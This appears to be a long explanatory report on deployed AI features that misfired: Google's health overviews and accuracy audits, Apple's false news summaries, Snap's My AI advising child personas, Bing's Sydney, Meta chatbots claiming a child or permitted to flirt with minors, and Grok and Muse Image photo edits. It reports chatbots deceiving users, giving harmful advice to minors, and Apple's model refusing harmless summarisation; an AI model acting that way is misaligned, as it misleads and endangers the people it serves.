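Google holds health searches to a stricter standard than most other searches. Its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that for many health searches, overviews will tell people when to consult an expert. In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found that searching "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" produced an overview with many numbers, little context and no allowance for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust warned that people with serious liver disease can get normal results. An overview could therefore list correct ranges and still falsely reassure a patient, and a tester who only checked the numbers against a textbook would miss the problem.

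Google removed the overviews for that search and for the same question about "liver function tests", but "lft reference range" still produced one, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a reprint of the Guardian's follow-up. Removing overviews for exact phrases, like using a blocklist, misses other wordings of the same question. In 2024 Google had written that it doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one. When asked about these removals, it declined to discuss individual cases and said it works on broad improvements.

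Google also left up overviews about cancer and mental health that experts had described as "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". It defended them by saying that they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek advice. A month later, the Guardian found that the warnings did not appear when an overview first came up (Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). The Guardian chose its examples and asked experts to assess them, so its findings do not show how common such errors are.

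### Accuracy tests of AI Overviews

At the request of The New York Times, the startup Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. In 4,326 searches, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how a program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the known answer, and Oumi's own model checked every claim against the linked passages. People checked small samples of these judgements, including one sample of 25 accurate overviews.

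Oumi could locate all the linked passages for only 1,609 of the searches with Gemini 3. In that group, 91% of overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The passages supported 67% of individual claims. An overview contained about three claims on average, and often a single unsupported detail kept it from being fully supported.

Webb also compares the two models on 158 questions for which Oumi had usable results from both.

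| Result for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The Times reported that the share of correct answers with incomplete support rose from 37% to 56%. Those figures match the table's, which are shares of all 158 overviews. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. With so few questions, the rise of 19 percentage points is uncertain by about 11 points either way, but support probably did get worse.

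An unsupported claim may still be true, because Oumi checked claims only against the passages Google linked to, and the model may have used other text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited 55,393 trending queries and found 11% of 98,020 claims unsupported, a third of Oumi's rate. The two audits used different queries and may have applied different standards, but trending queries are closer to what people ordinarily look up.

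Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on a corrected version that Google made itself. This answers the first complaint well but not the second, because Google's version uses a subset of the same questions. In its own tests, Google found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, but said overviews do better because they look things up first.

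Looking up sources does not always prevent errors. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him, but said there was no record of his induction. SimpleQA, which uses questions with one right answer, also leaves out much of what people search for. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, give the example of someone who overhears talk of "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, and looks up the term. SimpleQA could not test whether that person gets a fair explanation.

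The most quoted figure from the Times article was that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure comes from applying the error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found overviews on 13.7% of its trending queries, and on 64.7% of the queries that were questions. At 13.7%, a 9% error rate would mean about 7 million wrong answers an hour. That estimate also depends on overviews being wrong as often for ordinary searches as for SimpleQA's questions.

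### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, some iPhones displayed a notification summary under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC's headline began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court", according to T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended*. The same notification contained accurate summaries of two other stories, about Syria and South Korea, which may have made the false one more believable.

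Other false alerts under the BBC's name announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. The BBC complained in December, and in January Apple promised to make the AI's role clearer, which critics thought was not enough. Later that month, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics, the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, though testing could not prove that the risk was zero.

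Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could now turn the summaries on or off by category and report mistakes, and that the text appeared in italics with the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Users who turned them on saw a warning in red that summarising "may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Apple said it had improved the summaries but gave no error rate. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that Apple kept the feature in the final release.

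Summaries of private messages had continued throughout the suspension. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested Apple's model on ambiguous texts, such as those where "she" could refer to either of two people. In more than 70,000 passages about two people with different jobs, the model's summaries tied the pronoun to one of them 77% of the time. Of those choices, 67% followed gender stereotypes, compared with about half if the choices had been random.

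In 900 other ambiguous passages, Apple Intelligence's summaries contained an invented association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a smaller Google model. One passage mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and a positive test result that could have belonged to either. The summary attributed the result to the gay client, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The auditors wrote the passages to be ambiguous, so the rates in real messages are probably much lower.

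AI Forensics used the model that Apple offers to app developers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, point out that developers cannot use the separate versions that Apple has trained further for tasks such as summarising. Neither audit therefore tested exactly what produces the notification summaries. An auditor could test this by sending invented messages to a real iPhone and reading the summaries, though this would be slow.

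### Microsoft's poll beside a death report

In October 2023, Microsoft Start, a news app, carried a Guardian article about the death of Lilie James, a water polo instructor found dead at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software placed a poll beside the article, asking readers, "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" The choices were murder, accident and suicide, according to Information Age's *Microsoft AI inserts distressing poll in article*. Some readers assumed the Guardian had written the poll and called for the journalist to lose her job.

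Microsoft removed the poll, switched off AI-generated polls on all news articles and began an investigation. The Guardian's chief executive, Anna Bateson, complained that the newspaper had asked Microsoft not to apply experimental AI to its journalism, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023).

The poll contained no false statements, and its question was clear and relevant to the article. A tester who checked only accuracy and relevance might well have approved it. Rewording it would not have made it acceptable, because the software should not have put any poll there.

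### Testing when to show nothing

To test a feature that runs without a user's request, testers need a sample of the text it will read. News alerts are fairly easy to collect because they are public. Apple could have run months of real BBC alerts through its model before launch. It would also have needed to test them in groups, since a summary of three headlines can mix up details that are clear in each one alone. Fifty alerts from one app in a day can form 19,600 different groups of three, so testers would have to sample the groups that arrive together. Private messages are harder to collect, so a company would need volunteers or invented conversations.

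A test sample for search has to include pages and dates as well as queries. When a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the AI overview said there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news article about it. That answer would have been fine while Hogan was alive. Testers can look for this fault by asking the same question before and after a major event.

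Tests should include cases where the right answer is no summary. Suppose testers collect 10,000 cases and decide in advance that a summary would help in 9,000 of them and that the other 1,000, such as reports of deaths, should have none. The software shows summaries for 8,100 of the first group and 50 of the second. It has wrongly withheld summaries in 10% of the first group and wrongly shown them in 5% of the second. If testers checked only the summaries shown, those 50 would be 0.6% of the total, and each might be accurate. Smart Reply's developers had already built a separate network to decide when to suggest nothing before the poll took place.

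Oumi's test could not measure whether the decision to show an overview was right. If a search produced no overview, the program waited a minute and tried again several times, although showing nothing may have been the right choice.

The same model can both refuse harmless requests and make up answers. When Pandey and colleagues gave Apple's developer model 310 harmless texts to summarise, it refused 18.4% of them, while three similar-sized models refused none. When asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, it confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. Making the model more cautious overall would reduce the invented answers but probably increase the refusals.

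The researchers got better results by generating several answers to each question and withholding them all if they conflicted. This cut confident fabrications from 75% to 3%, and the remaining answers were right 83% of the time instead of 43%. The method needs several times as much computation, which is a drawback on a phone that summarises every few minutes. It also wouldn't have prevented the advice to eat rocks if every attempt had relied on the same satirical page.

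### Benefits and risks that users did not choose

Google says people who use AI Overviews are more satisfied with their results, and that overviews help most with complicated questions that used to take several searches. Apple says its summaries reduce interruptions. These benefits are plausible, and correct overviews save a little time on each of a huge number of searches.

Whether a summary is worth showing depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. If *q* is the chance that it is right, and *b* and *c* are the benefit when it is right and the harm when it is wrong, compared with showing the ordinary results or the original message, then on average it does more good than harm when *qb* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or *q* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). *q* has to be above 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and above 99% if a mistake, for example about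 a liver test, does 99 times as much harm. Overviews that are right 91% of the time would meet the first standard but not the second.

Companies often rely on warnings to reduce *c*, such as the advice to double-check in the small print under each overview. But people who check every answer lose most of the time they saved, and they can't easily tell which answers need checking. Pandey and colleagues found that 15 visible features of short answers from Apple's developer model, such as length and hedging, were barely better than chance at separating confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Many people don't check anyway. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) admits that she usually trusts the AI's answers, even though she covers AI as a reporter.

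Letting people choose better answers the complaint that they never agreed to the risk. Apple's users can now choose whether to get summaries for each category of app, while some Google users still use browser extensions to hide overviews. But a reader's choice doesn't protect the people in the story or the publisher. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, the company began testing a setting in June 2026 that lets site owners keep their pages out of its AI features. Jeffery Battle had no similar way to control the use of his name in AI answers.

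Summarising news alerts also has unusually little benefit, because the publisher has already condensed the story into a line. When Apple brought the feature back, a MacRumors reader questioned the point of summarising a notification that is itself a summary.

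## Chatbots placed among a user's contacts

Snap's chatbot, My AI, appears at the top of Snapchat users' list of conversations, above their friends. Snap switched it on for everyone in spring 2023. Users still cannot remove it from the app, though Snap now lets them unpin it, according to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand*, which the state filed against Snap in June 2025. They can give it a name, an appearance and a personality, and Snap markets it as a friend. Unlike an AI summary, which is finished once someone has read it, a chatbot contact stays in the list, and people write to it much as they write to their other contacts.

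### What Snap sends with each message

My AI runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the feature in 2023, and its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes the feature in more detail than companies usually publish. When a user writes to My AI, Snap sends OpenAI the message, some of the user's earlier messages, a flag if their profile age is 13 to 17, and Snap's rules for how My AI should answer. It also sends the user's city if they have given Snapchat access to their location.

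Snap then checks OpenAI's answer against a list of terms and shows an error message if the answer contains one. Users who ask about certain sensitive subjects get vetted information and self-help resources instead. If Snap's software detects that the user may want to buy something, Microsoft supplies an advertisement to go in the reply. By November 2023 Snap was also storing "Memories", short summaries of earlier conversations, so that the chatbot could bring up facts about the user later.

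This is far more context than a sticker maker gets, and it should often let the model recognise a child describing a dangerous situation. But the flag is the same for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the term list is applied to each answer separately. Suggesting candles and music to a 13-year-old who is meeting a 31-year-old man is terrible advice, but it contains no word that belongs on a blocklist, since the same suggestion would be good advice for a couple's anniversary.

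Snap announced only in April 2023, after outside testers had published alarming conversations with My AI, that the chatbot would start taking a user's birth date into account even if the user never mentioned their age.

### A trial group with many teenagers

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. Its first data protection assessment is dated Friday 24 February, and paying Snapchat+ subscribers got My AI the following Monday. All UK users had it by 19 April, 51 days after that first release.

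Snap released the chatbot to subscribers first, and a staged release like this is normally a sensible precaution. Snap told the ICO that it sometimes gives subscribers new features first to see how its most engaged users receive them, but these users were also unusually young.

| Group in the UK | Approximate share aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|
| Daily users of Snapchat (reported in May 2024) | 14.5% |
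| Daily users with a Snapchat+ subscription, March 2023 | 25.5% |
| Daily users of My AI, 1 March to 18 April 2023 | 35.5% |
| Monthly users of My AI, April 2023 | 13% |

More than a third of the people using the least tested version on a typical day were therefore under 18. The second and third rows imply that a teenage subscriber was about 1.6 times as likely as an adult subscriber to use My AI on a given day, since (35.5/25.5) ÷ (64.5/74.5) ≈ 1.6.

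The fall to 13% in April may partly come from comparing a monthly count with a daily one. A monthly count includes everyone who tried the chatbot once, while a daily count gives more weight to people who come back. If 130 teenagers each use a chatbot on ten days in a month and 870 adults each use it on three, teenagers are 13% of the month's users but 33% of the users on an average day. The wider release must also have changed the mix of users, but the size of that change cannot be worked out from the two figures.

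With so many teenagers in the trial, Snap could have learned quickly how My AI treated them if staff had read enough of the conversations. Utah alleges that they did not. According to a less redacted version of the state's complaint, quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Snapchat gets Utah kids hooked* (2025), Snap stated internally that it was not monitoring My AI conversations for violations of its rules. Staff did record some problems in a document cited by the ICO, "Daily Log of Issues with My AI Responses", but it covers April to June 2023 and so starts when the subscribers' trial was nearly over.

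### What outside testers found

In March 2023, when only subscribers had My AI, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler told it he was 15, and it advised him on how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, signed up as a 13-year-old girl and told My AI she was going away with a 31-year-old man. It suggested candles or music to set the mood for her first sexual experience.

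Raskin's test shows why a chatbot contact is harder to make safe than a search box. The man's age, the girl's age and the trip came up in separate messages, and the model had to connect them to the question about making the evening special, which sounded harmless on its own. A tester who typed only that question would have got the same cheerful answer and seen nothing wrong with it.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection later ran its own tests. When an investigator asked My AI whether it remembered the user's age, it replied that it had no age on file and offered to remember one. The investigator gave an age of 12, which is below Snapchat's minimum of 13, and the chatbot kept chatting. When told that the user was really 8, it asked what she liked to do for fun. It advised an account registered to a 15-year-old girl on flirting with her Spanish teacher and proposed a sexual remark she could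 make to him. It also gave detailed advice on getting pregnant to an account whose stated age was first 10 and then 12.

These conversations were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the faults were easy to trigger with questions a teenager might ask. Snap had told the US Senate that it programmed My AI to follow its Community Guidelines and to consider a user's age group. By that standard, the chatbot was not behaving as Snap intended when it helped a 15-year-old hide her drinking, although the exchange could also be called misuse because she got what she asked for.

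In April 2023, Snap said that 0.01% of My AI's responses broke its rules, most often because the chatbot repeated a rude word the user had typed. Utah's complaint cites a later figure of nearly 10 billion messages from 150 million people. If the rate had stayed the same and each message got one reply, about a million replies would have broken the rules. Snap's reviewers would have missed the advice about candles, though, if they searched only for forbidden words.

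### Four assessments with the same error

UK law requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite safeguards, the company must consult the ICO before it starts. Snap's first assessment rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it "accepted". Snap released My AI without consulting the ICO, and three more versions of the assessment, in April and May, contained the same entry.

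Snap and the ICO first met about My AI on 20 April, the day after its release to all UK users. When the ICO asked for the assessment, Snap said it was a "live document" and declined to share it. The ICO obtained the first four versions in May and June, after issuing a formal demand.

In October 2023 the ICO threatened to make Snap stop offering My AI in the UK until it had produced a proper risk assessment. In the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, spoke of "a worrying failure" to identify the risks to children and other users. The provisional findings included a complaint that Snap had not explained why it removed an in-app warning against sharing confidential information with the chatbot.

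Snap replied that "high" was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had agreed on "medium" at meetings in late February, that someone had recorded it wrongly, and that nobody noticed as the entry passed from one version to the next. The entry concerned children, yet apparently nobody read it closely for three months. The ICO remarked that such an important error had survived four rounds of a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation.

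Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023, nearly nine months after the first release. In May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with the law, and that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. The ICO did not test My AI's answers, and it expressly declined to endorse some of Snap's reasoning, including the conclusion that people would, if anything, be more tentative with My AI than with older online services such as search engines. Utah's complaint, however, cites research by Nomisha Kurian at Cambridge suggesting that children often tell a friendly-seeming machine things they would not tell a person. Snap's assumption is also hard to believe because the company had given My AI a biography and put it above the user's friends.

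### The American cases

On 16 January 2025, days before a change of president, the Federal Trade Commission announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) says that the investigation began as a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) quotes the commission as finding "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to, but the commission gave no details. The complaint was not public, so outsiders learned nothing new from the referral about how the chatbot behaved.

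Three Democratic commissioners supported the referral and the two Republicans were absent, according to MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges*. One of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, was about to become the agency's head. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called the meeting "farcical" and opposed the complaint, which he thought conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. Snap said that the complaint contained inaccuracies, lacked concrete evidence and identified no tangible harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025).

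Utah sued on 30 June 2025 over Snapchat as a whole, including My AI, and a month later published passages that had been blacked out. The state alleges that Snap tested My AI for an unusually short time and that some of its senior engineering managers called the decision to launch quickly "reckless". Employees also allegedly warned that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything", according to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted, exposing “reckless” AI rollout*, which reproduces a state press release. The complaint describes the subscribers, including tens of thousands in Utah, as unknowing "guinea pigs".

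These are allegations, and the lawyers suing Snap chose the quotations, which are a few words long. Engineers call plans reckless fairly often, and the surrounding messages might soften the word. But the ICO's dates fit the claim that Snap moved fast, with less than two months between the idea and the first release. Snap says it has added safety and privacy protections since launch and continues to evaluate the chatbot, according to News From The States' *Previously redacted details in Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025).

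Snap had expected the suit and filed its own in federal court eleven days before Utah did. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the company argued that Utah was trying to impose age checks through litigation after a judge had blocked a state law that required them. It also relied on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, and named disappearing messages and its recommendation system as example features. The Section 230 defence is harder to apply to My AI, because Snap's own feature, not another user, produces the replies.

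Federal judge Jill Parrish refused at the outset to block Utah's suit, and in March 2026 she dismissed Snap's case without deciding these questions, to avoid interfering with the state court case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026).

West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026, again mostly over parts of the app other than its chatbot, My AI. The state's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said Snap had "rushed to launch" My AI without adequate testing, according to The Intelligencer's *W.Va. Sues Snapchat Over Child Safety Deceptions* (2026). The complaint refers to reported tests in which the chatbot denied being an AI, claimed to be a real 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026). West Virginia has not yet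 proved these allegations in court.

Both states rely on the same two conversations from March 2023, so the second lawsuit adds little evidence about them. West Virginia gives the girl's age as 12 and Utah as 13, probably because Raskin's imaginary girl was about to turn 13. Utah's own tests matter more, because the state presents them as evidence of faults that remained after Snap's repairs.

Both states also complain about My AI's access to users' locations. Snapchat's Ghost Mode hides a user's location from friends but not from My AI. Utah quotes an instruction in the chatbot's underlying code that reads "if Ghost Mode is on, you still know their location". McCuskey went further and said that My AI can access a child's location when location is turned off. This seems too strong, because Snap told the ICO that it shares only the city, and only for users who have given the app location access.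 Snap's website does explain that Ghost Mode has no effect on My AI. But if the company calls the chatbot a friend and lists it among friends, a child could reasonably expect Ghost Mode to hide her location from it too.

### Why long conversations drift

A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far. At the start, the developer's instructions make up most of the text. After fifty messages they are a small part of it, and the rest is what the user and the model have written. If the model has been sulky or flirtatious for ten messages, the most natural continuation is another reply in the same tone.

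Suppose a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each reply, and that once off course it stays there. In conversations of five replies, about 0.3% of all replies are bad. In conversations of fifty, 2.5% are bad, roughly eight times the share, although the model and the rules are the same. A test of single questions would measure 0.1%.

In February 2023, the month My AI was first released, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which also used an OpenAI model, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. During their two-hour conversation it also called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Roose had steered it towards any hidden wishes it might have, so this was not a typical search, but other users were posting hostile or hurt-sounding replies that the chatbot had given to much milder provocation.

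Microsoft said that week that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes responded in the tone people used with it. On 17 February the company limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day (a turn is one question and one reply). Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more, so a limit inconvenienced few people. Within days Microsoft began raising the limit, first to six turns.

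There may have been an earlier warning. In November 2022, someone wrote on Microsoft's public support forum that a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" was rude and had told them it was useless to report it. Microsoft later told The Verge that it had begun testing a chat feature with that code name in India in late 2020, using earlier models. The complaint could therefore concern a different model from the one Roose used, and it is unclear whether anyone working on the launch saw it. However, the behaviour was much the same, and the complaint was easy to find.

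A turn limit suits a search engine, where people usually want an answer and then leave, much better than it suits a contact, which people expect to remember more than five messages. Five days after introducing the limits, Microsoft added Bing to its messaging service Skype, where people could invite it into group chats like any other contact. Snap's design is a compromise that sends OpenAI only a set number of recent messages. A bad exchange is eventually no longer sent, but "Memories" can carry parts of it forward. Snap keeps the text of conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account.

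Newer models behave more consistently over long conversations, but the problem remains. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, as parts of the model's safety training weaken. Testers can measure this by asking the same sensitive question at the start of a conversation and again after 10, 50 and 200 ordinary messages, then comparing the failure rates.

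### False claims to be a person

In April 2024 a member of a private Facebook group for parents in New York asked about school programmes for children who are both gifted and disabled. Meta AI replied that it had such a child in one of these programmes. When members challenged it, it apologised and said that it was a language model with no experiences or children, the Associated Press reported. In another group, where neighbours give things away, it offered a camera and an air conditioner that did not exist.

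The parent may not have asked for an AI's opinion. Meta AI could join a group discussion when someone tagged it, but it could also answer a question that nobody else had answered within an hour. This question was meant for people with children, and nearly every useful answer in such a group begins with something like "my daughter". As with Smart Reply's "I love you", the system produced the kind of reply that people usually write there. The same model would have been less likely to invent a child in a separate chatbot window, because people there usually ask for facts rather than personal experience.

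Meta could filter out first-person claims about family, possessions or a past. This would catch "I have a child" but could miss "our school was wonderful", and it would interfere with role-play that users have requested. It would be more reliable for the system to recognise questions that only a person can answer and stay silent. A parent asking about schools loses nothing if the chatbot doesn't reply, but a made-up recommendation could affect where a disabled child goes.

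The best-known early failure in a social setting came from a deliberate attack by users, whereas the New York parent had asked an ordinary question. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016. Users set out to make it post racist abuse, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

### Meta's AI characters and the rules behind them

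Meta also offers AI characters, created by the company or its users, on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. They have names, pictures and personalities. Claiming to have a personal life is part of the product, so how they interact with users depends on which kinds of relationship the company allows.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rules, written for the people who build and train the chatbots, allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples allowing these conversations were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

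A coalition of 44 state attorneys general then wrote to Meta and eleven other AI companies and brands, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, telling them to stop harming children, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey joins coalition demanding companies end predatory AI interactions*. The coalition did not write to Snap.

My AI's answer about candles broke Snap's rules against sexual content, whereas Meta's chatbots could have flirted with children while following Meta's rules exactly. Graders scoring conversations against those rules would have passed the flirting and measured a failure rate of zero, however many conversations they read. More testing against the same rules cannot reveal this kind of fault, so someone has to review the rules, ideally a person outside the team that wrote them.

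Meta's explanation also leaves open whether the passage on children was a mistake. The passage set a particular age cutoff and distinguished between particular kinds of language, which suggests that somebody had thought about it. Still, a wrong example can easily slip into a 200-page document, as Snap's "high" did into a much shorter one.

Later in August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm or eating disorders with them. In October it announced controls that would let parents block the characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension covers people who gave a teenager's birth date and people Meta's software identifies as likely teenagers. They can still use Meta AI, the general assistant.

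Snap lets parents decide whether My AI can reply to their child. This protects children whose parents know about the setting and use it, but they may not be the children most at risk. A suspension protects every teenager a company can identify, but it also takes AI characters away from those who used them harmlessly.

### A test of ten chatbots

Comparisons between built-in and stand-alone chatbots are rare. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published one in March 2026. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys told ten popular chatbots about plans for violence. The 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, included school shootings and political attacks. The conversations moved from signs of distress or anger to questions about targets and weapons, and the researchers recorded whether the chatbot helped.

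The ten chatbots included My AI, which refused to help in 54% of its answers, and Meta AI, which helped in 97%. Only Perplexity, an AI search service, helped more often, doing so every time. Anthropic's Claude, a stand-alone chatbot, refused most often, at 68%.

The researchers asked for help with violence, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer. My AI refused more often than most of the stand-alone products, which suggests that a chatbot in a contact list is not necessarily worse than one that people seek out. The results for the two built-in assistants also differed by much more than chance would explain. Both companies know a user's stated age, and Snap passes an under-18 flag to the model with every message, but My AI still helped a supposed 13-year-old with a planned attack in nearly half of its answers.

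## Features that reuse or publish people's content

Someone whose photo an AI tool has altered may never have used the tool and may not know the altered picture exists, whereas a teenager who gets bad advice from My AI has at least started the conversation.

A social platform supplies the three things a person needs to make and spread a fake picture of someone: a photo, software to alter it and an audience. It often stores photos under people's real names, and its users may include those people's friends and colleagues. On X, formerly Twitter, users could type a prompt under any photo and have the chatbot Grok change it, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. Grok's account then posted the result on X.

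A model can do what the user asked and still harm someone else. Suppose a man tags a colleague's account and asks for a picture of her asleep at her desk. The model draws a good likeness, the output filter detects nothing violent or sexual, and the man gives the result a thumbs-up. Nobody has asked the colleague, who may be the only person to object.

### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

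On 7 July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, the first image model from its Superintelligence Labs. Users of the Meta AI app could mention a public Instagram account in a prompt, and the model would use that account's photos to make a new picture. Meta suggested using the feature for event invitations, mock-ups of joint projects and personalised graphics, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026).

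Meta had switched this on for every adult with a public account. Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) describes two new settings, one for posts and profile photos and one for Reels (short videos), both on by default. Instagram's support page told people they would not be notified about content that others made with Meta's AI features. Turning the settings off did not remove pictures that others had already made. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* reports finding the option switched on in France too, despite the EU's strict privacy laws.

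The lack of notice made the default worse, because an opt-out protects only people who know about it, and most people would have learned about it from a notification. If 95 of every 100 account holders had never heard of the setting, at most five could have refused, and Meta would have treated the other 95 as willing.

Objections came within a day. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents actors and other performers, asked Meta on 8 July to use people's likenesses only if they opted in, according to TheWrap's *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*. IQ Magazine's *Meta rolls back Muse AI tool after talent agency outcry* reports that another agency, UTA, also objected. On 9 July the performers' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users to opt out. The actor Hannah Einbinder told her followers to turn the feature off, and ordinary users complained on Reddit. Public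 Citizen, a US consumer group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

Meta at first defended the design. A spokesperson said the feature had "strong controls and safety guardrails from day one", excluded private accounts and accounts belonging to under-18s, and let adults opt out in a couple of clicks. Alexandr Wang, who heads Superintelligence Labs, told Axios the company was thinking about what to do next.

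Meta removed the function on the afternoon of 10 July, a little over three days after launch. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company wrote that it had meant to provide a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but had heard that the feature "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*).

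Meta withdrew only the option to mention other people's accounts. Muse Image can still combine photos a user uploads, so the man in the office could save his colleague's profile picture and upload it. This takes slightly longer, which probably deters some casual jokes but not a determined harasser. The update does not mention the pictures people made during those three days.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), a long technical post also published on launch day, reports that Muse Image ranked second for both creating and editing pictures on Arena, which scores models by people's preferences. It describes an invisible watermark that marks pictures as AI-generated. The watermark helps someone who already has a suspicious picture, but doesn't alert the person in it. The post gives no results from any test of whether the people depicted accepted the pictures, though Meta may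 have run one privately.

Meta also has a more careful design, described in its help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*. In the Meta AI app and its video feed, Vibes, people add their own likeness and choose who may use it, from "Only me" to "Everyone". The app notifies them when someone uses it, and they can delete the result, even if it is an unpublished draft. This kind of consent is therefore technically possible in Meta's apps.

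### Grok's edits of people's photos

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress or sexualise people in ordinary photos. Most of the people in the photos were women, and some were children. Grok's developer, xAI, and X belonged to the same group of companies.

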